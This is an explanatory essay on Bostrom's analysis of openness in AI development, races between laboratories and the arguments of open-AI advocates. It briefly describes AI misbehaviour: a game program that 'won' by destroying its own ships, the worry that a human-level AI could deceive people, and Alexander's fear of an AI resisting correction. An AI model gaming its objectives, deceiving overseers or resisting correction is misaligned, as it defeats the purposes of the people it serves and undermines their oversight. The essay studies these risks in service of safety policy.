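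On the other hand, if superintelligence would protect people from other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease, its earlier arrival would leave less time for them to happen first. Bostrom gave all these effects of speed fairly little weight, because a bit more openness would change the arrival date only modestly.

Bostrom gave much more weight to how openness would affect the race to develop advanced AI. Openness would narrow the gaps between competitors near the end of the race, and a developer with a narrow lead could not stop for safety work without losing it. A closer race would also make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits, which Bostrom called attractive, but it might leave the world too divided to manage dangerous technologies. He judged that, for someone whose main aim is to prevent a catastrophe, a closer race would be negative overall, for both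 the political problem and the control problem.

### Do people alive today count for more?

That judgement depends on how one values future lives. Many people care most about those who already exist, while others think a life in the distant future matters just as much as one today. Bostrom thought these views could lead to different conclusions about openness, and he did not choose between them in the paper.

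People who give future generations equal weight should worry mainly about existential risk, the risk of extinction or another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Delaying superintelligence by a few years hardly matters to them, because a future that might last for millions of years would only start slightly later. The delay could matter a great deal to people alive today. Bostrom supposed that superintelligence might let people live far longer and in extreme prosperity, and almost 1% of the population dies each year without that chance.

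Bostrom didn't put the benefit of earlier superintelligence and the added risk of extinction on one scale, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that superintelligence, if it goes well, stops people dying. Bringing it forward by a year then saves nearly 1% of the people alive, while raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point kills, on average, 1% of them. So a person who counts only existing people should accept roughly one extra percentage point of risk for each year gained. If avoiding extinction would lead to a future with a thousand times as many people as are alive now, and they all count equally, the acceptable risk falls to about a thousandth of a percentage point.

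The calculation also shows that openness isn't necessarily better even if only existing people count, since extinction would kill them too. If openness brought superintelligence forward by six months and added two percentage points to the risk of extinction, it would do more harm than good on either view.

In an endnote, Bostrom gives existing people another reason to favour openness. A future civilisation might have such vast resources that even a tiny share would give someone everything they could want. Getting some share would then matter far more than getting a large one. A self-interested person might reasonably prefer a closer race, because it makes the benefits more likely to be spread widely. Bostrom says only that this makes a closer race "more plausible" as something to want, not that a closer race is a good idea.

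Bostrom returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a working paper released in December 2016 and later revised (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016). They separate the aim that humanity should eventually reach its full potential from the aim that this should happen soon enough for existing people to enjoy some of it. In their view, the weight each aim deserves depends on a person's values. They also point out that selfish people would not necessarily want superintelligence soon. Its arrival could be dangerous, so someone who cares much more about the next few years than about a very long life might prefer to postpone it until they are "at death's door".

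### What outsiders could add

Bostrom found that openness has several long-term benefits, which Alexander had mostly not discussed. They come from letting more people examine the work, contribute to it and plan around it.

One argument for openness is that it lets outside experts help make AI safer. Bostrom replied that it also lets them help make AI more capable, so it favours safety only if it helps safety work more. He thought it might, because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. They can see when a system fails at its job, but an unsafe system may show no sign of danger until it is too late. If insiders tend to be too optimistic, they will mostly misjudge safety, so outsiders would be most useful there. Bostrom compared this to a dispute in medicine at the time, in which epidemiologists questioned whether flu researchers should make viruses more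 transmissible in order to study them.

Outsiders might also have better motives. Everyone benefits from safe AI, whoever pays for the work, so a company has less reason to invest in safety than in a better product. Academics and charities lack the same commercial incentives and may choose to work on safety. This is far from certain, and Bostrom noted that volunteers might prefer to make AI more powerful because that is more fun or shows off their skill.

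The argument reverses for an unusually altruistic and careful group, because opening up would bring in people who care less about safety than its own members do. Alexander's Dr. Good, who works in secret, is in this position. Bostrom accepted the logic but warned, as Alexander had not, that most groups will think of themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded "whether or not they really are so". A laboratory could easily use the exception to excuse secrecy it wanted for other reasons, and outsiders would find this hard to detect because the evidence would be secret too.

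Openness could help people who never use the code. If governments and the public know what AI can do and what developers expect next, they can plan for it and put more money into safety if the danger proves real. A government could also see when to take over a leading project. Bostrom was not sure whether that would be good, and thought it might depend on who would otherwise control advanced AI. A laboratory can make all this possible by being honest about its capabilities and plans, without releasing code.

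The remaining benefit is goodwill. Developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI, even if somebody else builds it first, have less reason to put speed ahead of safety and will find it easier to cooperate. Openness today might create that expectation if it became an established norm, or if particular developers made promises they could not easily abandon. Bostrom thought this would help with both the control problem and the political problem.

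### A verdict for each kind of openness

Because these benefits come from different kinds of openness, Bostrom gave a separate verdict on each.

| What the developer shares | In favour | Against | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Ideas spread sooner, and outsiders can study advanced systems | A closer race when superintelligence is near | Good in the near term; probably harmful in the final stages, if preventing existential catastrophe is the main aim |
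| Data | Much as for code, though many data sets suit only one application | Users' privacy | Similar to code in many ways |
| Safety techniques and analysis of risks | Everyone can use the methods and look for faults | May reveal other sensitive information | "Unambiguously good", if not too much else leaks out |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | May make the race worse | Mixed |
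| Values, goals and governance | Builds trust and helps projects whose aims many people share | No specific objection | Generally welcome |

OpenAI's launch promises were mostly about papers, code and patents, the kinds of openness that drew Bostrom's most serious long-term objection. The founders had also published their general goal, a kind of openness Bostrom favoured, but they had no safety techniques to share yet.

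The table is only useful if a developer can share one kind of information without giving away another, and Bostrom included the qualifier "to the extent that it is possible". This separation is hardest for safety techniques, because outsiders testing a method for controlling an advanced system may need the system itself, or at least a detailed description of how it works. Bostrom wanted developers to let outsiders contribute where this was possible "without disclosing too much sensitive information", but he didn't explain how much would be too much. If developers can't share safety techniques without also disclosing sensitive information, the strongest recommendation in the table conflicts with the strongest objection.

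Bostrom also described two positions on who should be told about AI capabilities, without taking a side. People who trust experts might want to inform only scientists and officials, for fear of a controversy like the one over genetically modified food in Europe. People who favour direct democracy would answer that the issue is too important to leave to programmers, executives and government insiders.

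Bostrom gave more practical advice on goals, suggesting that developers hold shares in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate. Competitors who would gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners or to work against that rival. A neutral third party might monitor their progress and help settle disputes. He also favoured public endorsement of the principle that advanced AI should serve only the common good.

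### Starting open and closing later

Alexander's argument was weak when applied to a laboratory that published for years and then stopped. Bostrom considered this possibility, which led him to the most original part of his paper.

Bostrom began by noting that knowledge spreads even when it isn't published. If a laboratory published an algorithm in 2016 and superintelligence arrived thirty years later, every serious competitor would by then have learned or rediscovered the algorithm anyway, so publishing it would have little effect on who was ahead at that point. The main objection to openness about science and code, that it makes the final race to superintelligence closer, might therefore not apply to anything a laboratory released in 2016.

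This suggests that a laboratory could be open and collect the near-term benefits while advanced AI was far away, then switch to secrecy "at the appropriate time", before openness became dangerous.

Bostrom then pointed out that the plan undermines one of the main reasons to want openness, the hope of preventing a monopoly on the benefits of advanced AI. A laboratory that keeps the option of closing can close just when it has something worth monopolising, so openness of this kind, he wrote, "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI".

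The loss matters because other developers act on what they expect. A rival that is sure the leader will share can be patient, but if it knows the leader may stop publishing at any moment, it has to prepare for that, most naturally by racing. A promise that the leader can withdraw therefore gives rivals little reassurance, even if the leader means it sincerely.

A binding promise of openness would reassure competitors, but it would also oblige the laboratory to keep publishing in the final stages, when Bostrom thought publication most dangerous. He recognised that such a promise would make the race closer while giving competitors less reason to rush, but he didn't say which effect would be stronger. The answer determines whether a laboratory should want to be able to stop publishing.

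Bostrom concluded that people who oppose openness in the late stages may still favour it in the early ones, because its drawbacks are smaller then. He qualified this in an endnote, where he noted that if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, a laboratory that starts out open may lose an option that a closed one would keep. He did not explain why closing might be harder, but his remarks about recruitment suggest that researchers who joined in order to publish might leave if they had to stop. The same difficulty would make a promise of openness somewhat more believable.

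The plan also depends on recognising when to stop being open. Bostrom's reasoning about early releases assumes that advanced AI is "reasonably far off", and he offered no test for when that stops being true. If progress is gradual, a laboratory may see the danger coming and stop sharing its work in time. In a hard takeoff of the kind Alexander feared, it might have published the decisive idea before anyone recognised its importance.

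A laboratory might soften the dilemma by committing to share the benefits of AI without promising to share its code, though Bostrom did not present the idea that way. If competitors owned shares in one another, as he suggested elsewhere in the paper, each would profit from a rival's success even if the rival kept its methods secret. Such an arrangement would be harder to abandon than a habit of publishing. OpenAI announced nothing like it in 2015, and its certificate of incorporation left it free to abandon openness.

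### How readers took the paper

Some readers took this as a case for secrecy. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), the technology publisher's reading list, recommended the report on 4 May and summed it up as "An argument for a closed-source singularity". The singularity is a popular name for the moment when AI advances beyond human understanding. The item quoted the second half of Bostrom's abstract but left out the first, where he judged the short-term effects of openness to be mostly beneficial.

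Bostrom thought that openness about code in the final stages of AI development would probably be harmful from the perspective of someone who cares most about existential risk. But he set no date for those stages and did not ask laboratories to keep their work at the time secret. From a near-term perspective, he wrote, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable".

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later blog post attacking OpenAI's founding, lists Bostrom's paper and Alexander's essay as further reading on why sharing very destructive technology "might be extremely harmful". The listing is accurate, but it implies that Bostrom's conditional analysis and Alexander's polemic make the same case. The post is closer to Bostrom's view than this suggests, because its author thinks it is better to share research that isn't dangerously close to superintelligence. Krakovna (2016), in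 *Clopen AI*, simply called Bostrom's paper "thorough".

Bostrom mentioned OpenAI only twice, once to note that it had built openness into its "brand identity" and once to quote Musk's hope of empowering as many people as possible as an example of the argument against monopoly. He did not assess the laboratory's plans. To judge OpenAI using his paper, a reader would also have to estimate how far away superintelligence was, decide how much future generations count, and guess whether OpenAI would still be publishing when it mattered.

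## How would openness make a race to advanced AI more dangerous?

Bostrom objected to openness late in AI development mainly because it would make the race closer. If everyone can use the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, and more groups come close to the front. He argued that the leader could then no longer pause to make its system safe or accept a safe system that performs worse.

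### What a lead is for

Pausing matters most if developers can't do all the safety work in advance. Part of the control mechanism might depend on the details of the finished AI, so that nobody could build or test that part until everything else worked. Bostrom gave an example in which this last stage took six months. A team with a 12-month lead could do the work and still be six months ahead. A team with a three-month lead (Dr. Good, in Alexander's terms) would be only halfway through when its rival (Dr. Amoral) caught up, and the rival could take the lead by skipping the work and launching at once.

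The example depends on the rival's carelessness as much as on its speed. If the rival also stopped for six months, the leader would finish first even with a three-month lead. A leader needs to know how far behind the nearest careless team is, and that team may not be in second place.

The other option, accepting worse performance, could require a much longer lead. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If better hardware and algorithms doubled the speed of AI every year, a developer would need about 6.6 years to make up the difference, so a 12-month lead would be far too short. He thought developers might have to accept the slower speed only until someone found a control method that didn't slow the system down. Even if safe AI always stayed slower, a leader with enough time might bring about a worldwide arrangement to keep the faster, more dangerous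 kind from ever being launched, but a close rival would leave too little time for this.

Competitors could in principle all agree to wait, but openness makes this harder by increasing the number who would have to agree. Bostrom expected a large enough pool to contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. He gave no figures, but as an illustration, if each team independently has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one will is 27% among three teams and 88% among twenty.

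This calculation assumes that the teams decide independently. If they all follow the same evidence or the same regulator, their decisions will tend to agree and extra teams will add less danger. If they always all go ahead or all hold back, the chance stays at 10% however many teams there are. But a team's willingness to take risks may depend on how many rivals it has and how close they are, which would make a crowded race more dangerous than the calculation suggests.

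### A game of speed and safety

Two years before OpenAI's launch, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this temptation as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

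Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the game's Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They did this for cases where teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

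The calculation is simplest when the teams have no information. Suppose that *n* teams all choose a safety level *s*, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the difference in value to the team between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams mean less safety because each one is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

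When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. A leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The leader can only be as careful as its lead allows, which is very close to Bostrom's later argument about pausing.

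With µ set at 2, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams makes all of these races more dangerous. Enmity between teams does too, except when two teams with no information about capabilities are already completely safe. Surprisingly, having that information also tends to increase the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners. Bostrom cited this result in an endnote as a reason openness about capabilities might make a race worse even if it revealed nothing about how to build AI.

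Both results have exceptions. A larger field can be safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because weak teams take more risks than strong ones but rarely beat several others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Public information can be safer than private information when both µ and enmity are low. With two teams and both figures at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

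Armstrong and colleagues did not include publication in the game, but shared algorithms would probably let more teams compete and narrow the spread of capabilities, which corresponds to a lower µ. In a race between two teams at maximum enmity, lowering µ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 0% to 50% when no team knows any team's capability, from 33% to 67% when each team knows only its own, and from 42% to 67% when teams know everyone's.

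Sharing might also make competitors less hostile, and Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. In their model, when capabilities are wholly unknown or wholly public, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on the spread of capabilities (µ) divided by enmity (*e*). Openness that halved the spread would therefore have to halve enmity to keep the risk the same. If it also attracted more teams, it would have to reduce enmity further.

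These percentages aren't forecasts, because the game isn't based on data about real laboratories. It is most useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, and later researchers have found that some of these effects change direction when they relax the game's assumptions.

### Luck, hostility and time to respond

In the original game, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a version with two competing states. They called a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time. As decisiveness increases without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model turns into the original game.

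They found that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners more reliably helps a state win. Public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plotted, with an enmity of 0.9, public information became riskier at a decisiveness of about 6. In less decisive races, public information mostly reduces the danger, because a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to cut corners.

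Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it barely tests the model, but it shows that hiding real capabilities can start a race as well as prevent one.

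This finding is about revealing capabilities, so it does little to weaken Bostrom's objection to publishing code. Another result strengthens that objection. In the original game, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one too, both states took fewer precautions, because neither controlled the whole risk. Open release would probably have a similar effect, because many groups could run the same dangerous system.

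Whether a narrower gap is more dangerous may depend on how hostile the competitors are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses a model in which a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Helping it catch up is then a bad idea, as Bostrom would expect. But between bitter enemies, a larger gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of work.

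*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for worrying about whoever is behind. Participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were losing, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Publishing algorithms might make a laggard less desperate by closing the gap, but it would also make the leader less secure. People playing a simplified game may behave differently from companies with billions of dollars at stake.

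A more basic limitation is that players in the original game choose their safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, both racing and restraint can be stable. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer stable.

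Two evenly matched firms can therefore both pause, which Bostrom feared close competition would make impossible. Each has a lot to lose from a disaster and can see if the other presses ahead. This works less well when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can then build a lead before the other responds. So transparency about capabilities helps here, whereas it usually hurt in the 2013 game. Knowing that a rival is close can tempt a firm to press ahead in a single decision, but over a longer period it also lets competitors check on each other.

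The result is encouraging for a race between two firms, but much less so for a race among the many competitors that Bostrom expected openness to produce. Competitors may also stop being transparent once they start racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy.

### Could complete openness end the race?

Two recent economic models support the claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

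Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win. In the same model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too.

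In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) found that this response might be modest. Gan modelled laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. In the main example, three laboratories each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory nearly stops this research, the other two reduce their share only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three nearly stopped, the risk would fall to 6%.

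The risk also rises with the number of laboratories, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% figure from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so the levels of risk are assumptions. The comparisons between them are more informative, though they also depend on those assumptions.

Gan also reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Bostrom's. If every laboratory publishes each advance in capability immediately, none can get ahead, so research no longer improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory also has to weigh the whole danger its research adds, because that research speeds up everyone. In this ideal case, the three laboratories slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The period of rapid progress lasts 69 months, compared with 18 in the race, and the risk falls from 75% to 6%.

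The two authors disagree because they make different assumptions about the last step. Bostrom's competitors share their algorithms, but one can still continue alone when the others pause. In Gan's ideal case, no competitor can do that, because the others would immediately have whatever it discovered. Gan acknowledges that real openness falls short of this ideal. A delay before publication gives a laboratory a head start, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. All the laboratories in the model also have the same incentives, so none of them is a Dr. Amoral who would go ahead regardless of the danger.

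Partial openness may therefore be worse than either full openness or full secrecy. It brings competitors close together but still lets each of them win by keeping one important discovery secret. OpenAI's founders had promised something like partial openness in 2015. They meant to share by default but could make exceptions, and they couldn't make anyone else publish.

### Who would hold the power?

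Bostrom agreed with Musk that a closer race would make a monopoly on advanced AI less likely, but he also considered who would gain influence instead.

If everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more. Money can buy it, many countries have some, and governments can partly control it. Bostrom thought a single company was more likely to make a decisive discovery in secret than to acquire most of the world's computers. Openness would therefore tend to give influence over AI to those who already had wealth and political power. People who trust existing governments and elites more than whichever laboratory happens to succeed might prefer that. But openness would still not give everyone AI powers, because code is of little use to people who can't afford to run it.

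Openness could have the opposite effect if the main obstacle is a missing idea and computing power is already plentiful. Secrecy favours large groups, because a group that can't learn from others has to make every discovery itself. If research is public, a small group only needs to add the final insight. Bostrom illustrated the advantage of size with a toy model in an endnote.

In this model, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds each idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds each idea with probability *p* = 1 − exp(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. A group of *n* people who share their results finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − exp(−*rny*), and all of them with probability *q*ᵏ. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to succeed.

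Bostrom put no numbers into the formula, but an example shows how quickly the advantage grows. Suppose that *r* is 0.1, and that a lone researcher and a group of ten each work for one year on an AI that needs five ideas. The lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding each idea and about 1 chance in 128,000 of finding all five. The group has a 63% chance of finding each idea and about a 10% chance of finding all five. The group is about 12,900 times as likely to find all five, although it has only ten times as many people.

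If four of the five ideas are public, the group's chance of finding the last one is 63% and the loner's is 9.5%, so the group's advantage falls to less than 7 to 1. This is why Bostrom thought that openness could, in some circumstances, make a small group more likely to capture the future. He didn't know whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck, so he couldn't say whether openness would strengthen or weaken those already in power.

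Bostrom himself called the model too simple to be realistic. It treats every idea as equally hard and independent of the others, and it leaves out the cost of computing power. It also assumes that ten people share everything perfectly and leak nothing, which becomes less plausible the longer they work. The ratio of 12,900 to 1 exaggerates the group's advantage in a race because it compares the chances of finishing within a single year. If both sides keep working until one of them has all five ideas, the loner finishes first about once in 665 races. Large groups still have a strong advantage under secrecy, but nothing in the model suggests that they would be more careful or more public-spirited than small ones.

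Governments would have a harder time taking over AI development if its science and code were open. Bostrom pointed out that the work would be spread across more places and countries, with less secret material for any one state to seize.

Openness would also make a singleton less likely. A singleton is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a dictatorship or a system in which many people share power and have a reliable way to settle global disputes. Someone could therefore want a singleton and still oppose letting a small group control the future.

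Bostrom's main reason for wanting a world with a single top-level decision-maker was that some future technology might make attack much easier than defence. He gave the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and could devastate the natural environment, but is extremely expensive to protect against. In a multipolar world, where many independent actors hold advanced AI, one of them would probably release such an organism sooner or later, whether in a war, by accident or in a failed blackmail attempt. The more actors had the technology, the harder this would be to prevent.

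Bostrom also worried about digital minds, meaning AIs whose welfare might matter. Their owners would have an incentive to keep copying them until one more copy, working as hard as possible, earned only enough to cover its electricity and hardware. A country that passed laws to protect them might simply lose the business to another country, since software can move easily. Protecting digital minds would therefore take global coordination, which he thought might be easier to achieve if fewer actors had advanced AI at the start. But those few actors might well agree on an arrangement that served only themselves.

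## How did advocates of open AI defend it?

OpenAI's founders had defended openness mostly in interviews. In early 2016, Ben Goertzel, Bill Hibbard and colleagues made a more developed case in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* and invited readers to sign a petition. Goertzel had founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Hibbard, a retired University of Wisconsin scientist, had argued for open AI years before OpenAI existed. His *Open Source AI* claimed that an open design would discourage corruption, let many people search for errors and encourage political cooperation. The petition, *Transparent AI*, by Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues, cited OpenAI as a recent example of the approach.

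The group wanted the public to know what organisations use AI for and how it works, and took this to include releasing code. When Hibbard (2016), in *Getting the word out about the petition*, asked supporters to publicise the petition, Krakovna objected that it conflated transparency with open-sourcing. She thought transparency was very important but that open-sourcing advanced AI was dangerous, especially buggy code that could do harm in the hands of laypeople. She added that OpenAI seemed to agree, and quoted Karpathy's remark that it was not obliged to share everything.

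Hibbard responded the next day with an essay, dated 16 March, that defends the petition and repeatedly answers Alexander's essay by title. That August, Krakovna listed a "response" beside Alexander's essay without naming its author, and it is very probably Hibbard's.

### Hibbard on secret projects

Hibbard thought that only a few institutions could afford the computing power needed for human-level AI, and that whoever won the race to build it would already be using that power fairly efficiently. He concluded that the winning system could not improve explosively, because its owner would have neither a vast supply of spare hardware nor much waste to eliminate. He also cited Matt Mahoney's argument that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing resources. An AI has to interact with the world to gain knowledge, which takes time.

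He also answered Alexander's idea that researchers could reach superintelligence by adding a zero to the number of simulated neurons. Mammal brains vary ten-thousandfold in volume, but the diameter of the network, roughly the number of connections a signal crosses between distant neurons, stays at about 2.6. Each neuron in a bigger brain needs more connections to keep the diameter the same.

Hibbard did not estimate the cost, but the number of connections needed can be roughly calculated. In a random network of *N* neurons with *k* connections each, the diameter is about log *N* / log *k*. If the diameter stays at 2.6, *k* grows as *N* to the power 1/2.6, so ten times as many neurons need about 2.4 times as many connections each, or 24 times as many in total. Adding Alexander's extra zero to the number of neurons would therefore cost more than it seems to, but a rich developer might still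 be able to afford it. An artificial network also might not need to copy this feature of brains.

Hibbard concluded from all this that a fast takeoff was unlikely and that early human-level systems would be hard to hide. Open source might help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral start a secret project, but governments could use AI to help find it, and could then stop it. "Overwhelming public opinion for AI transparency" would make them act, and the petition was meant to build that opinion. He also hoped that the best developers would come to refuse secret work.

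Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, was more specific about detection. Governments already spent heavily on finding nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and he thought they could find advanced AI by its use of processors, network bandwidth and electricity, and by its need for data. In a message to a member of the petition's group, Bill (2016), evidently Hibbard, had suggested that monitoring or inspection might depend on the scale of computing power. He described his instincts as somewhat libertarian, but had come to believe that a fully libertarian approach to AI would be a disaster.

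The argument about computing power is the strongest part of this defense because it is a direct objection to Alexander's assumption that anyone could run the plans. He eventually gave up that assumption. The argument about data is weaker, since an AI could learn a great deal from books and websites that its developer had quietly copied.

Inspectors might also find a project without being able to stop it. Dr. Amoral might run a large, well-known company, or work for the government that is supposed to do the inspecting. If inspectors can find every large project, they can find the careless ones whether or not Dr. Good publishes anything. Detection therefore makes openness less dangerous but doesn't give Dr. Good a reason to release code.

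Hibbard also quoted Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu to argue that publishing algorithms gave up little advantage. Ng had said that "Data is the defensible barrier, not algorithms" and that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. A year may be a small advantage for a company selling products, but in Bostrom's example of pausing, it is long enough to finish the safety work. If Ng's estimate held near the end of the race, it would be a reason to keep algorithms secret.

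### Goertzel on what open development would produce

Four days after Hibbard, Goertzel answered the petition's critics in *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. He concedes that a given AGI system might be safer with a well-chosen group than with the general public. That would depend on how good the group was, how many malevolent or irresponsible people there were, how much hardware the system needed, and whether the rest of the world would start a fight over being shut out.

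Goertzel thought the critics were wrong to compare open and closed handling of the same system, because a system's design depends on who builds it. He expected an open project to attract a more varied set of able people, with no commercial goal to narrow their thinking. He thought even a well-meaning company would overlook some promising directions and some risks because it had a product in mind. In his view, the choice was probably between a worse AGI that a closed group owned and a more robust and beneficial one that nobody owned.

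His main evidence was open-source software, especially the Linux operating system. Volunteers had often done worse than companies at polishing what users see, but they were good at the complex technical core, which he thought AGI would resemble. The petition's article had made a similar comparison. Goertzel and colleagues noted that experimental AI systems had already met their goals in ways that broke their designers' unstated assumptions. They argued that the world's computer scientists could find such faults if they could see how the systems worked, as the Linux community finds security holes.

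Linux is good evidence that outsiders find faults, but it is less useful for judging faults that do damage before anyone can fix them. When somebody discovers a hole in an operating system, programmers write a patch and users install it, and the operating system doesn't resist. Alexander feared an AI that would resist correction. The comparison therefore suits the period when AI systems are weak enough to correct, which is also when Bostrom thought openness did more good than harm.

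Goertzel also pointed out that a careful, elite group could always copy the open code and perfect its own version. However, Dr. Amoral could copy the same code and use it without perfecting it first.

Goertzel thought secrecy made some sense if AGI needed only one fairly simple trick and people could trust whoever knew it. But he expected AGI to need many components that did different jobs in different ways, which would let academics and hobbyists improve parts that no company cared about. He also doubted that a company or a government could keep such a complex design secret, because it would take years to develop, and in that time staff would change jobs and spies would get in. If he was right, Dr. Good would gain little time by not publishing.

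He admitted that openness probably made it more likely that a "nasty group" would get hold of AGI. But he thought closed development would make accidents more likely, both by well-meaning groups and by groups with narrow commercial or military aims. A military AGI might start an arms race, and a commercial one might provoke public anger and attacks by hackers. He did not quantify any of these risks, so his conclusion depends on his strong suspicion that open projects build safer systems. He said that neither side had a knockout argument.

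### Learning from weaker systems

Daniel, a Slate Star Codex commenter who had proposed testing AI at the level of a rat, made another argument for openness. Daniel restated the control problem as a question that experiments could answer, which was whether bugs get worse, not better, as programs approach human-level intelligence. If some designs stayed safe as they became smarter and others did not, Daniel wanted OpenAI to find out and publish the result, so that everyone else could be obliged to use the safe ones. A non-profit could disclose such problems when a company might not feel able to.

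Alexander argued that the step from rat to human differs in kind, using his example of contraceptives and another from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In Yudkowsky's example, a dog that tries to make its owner as happy as possible will act cute and lick them, a person will buy them a present, and a superintelligence will open their skull and glue electrodes to the pleasure centre. According to Alexander, nobody would learn to fear that last outcome by studying flatworms and rats.

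Daniel accepted much of this but offered an example that, if anything, weakens it. A program playing a space-battle game had "won" by destroying its own ships. The program was far less clever than a person, yet it found a solution that satisfied the rules and defeated their purpose. So weak systems can show the general kind of fault that Alexander feared, even if they don't show what form it will take later. They are less likely to show the other problem Daniel raised, that an AI as smart as a human could deceive people about what it was doing.

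Daniel then suggested asking a moderately capable AI to work out how people could keep control of it as it grew smarter. A commenter called Alphaceph thought that having an AI that correctly understood the problem would put people more than halfway to a solution. Another commenter disagreed, offering an analogy in which a Mr Evil forces a Professor Good to build a doomsday device. Both know that he can't stop her from building one that blows up only him. Knowing this doesn't help him, and if she has a solution, she isn't sharing it. CalmCanary answered that Mr Evil can't see into the professor's mind, and that anyone who can state the problem precisely enough for a subhuman AI to work on it has already made a lot of progress.

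Daniel was right that research could help show whether early tests give useful warning. But the proposal doesn't require much openness, since OpenAI could have published its test results and kept the systems private. Outsiders would then have had to take the results on trust, but that is a much smaller drawback than the ones Alexander saw in releasing a dangerous program.

### Would many AIs restrain a bad one?

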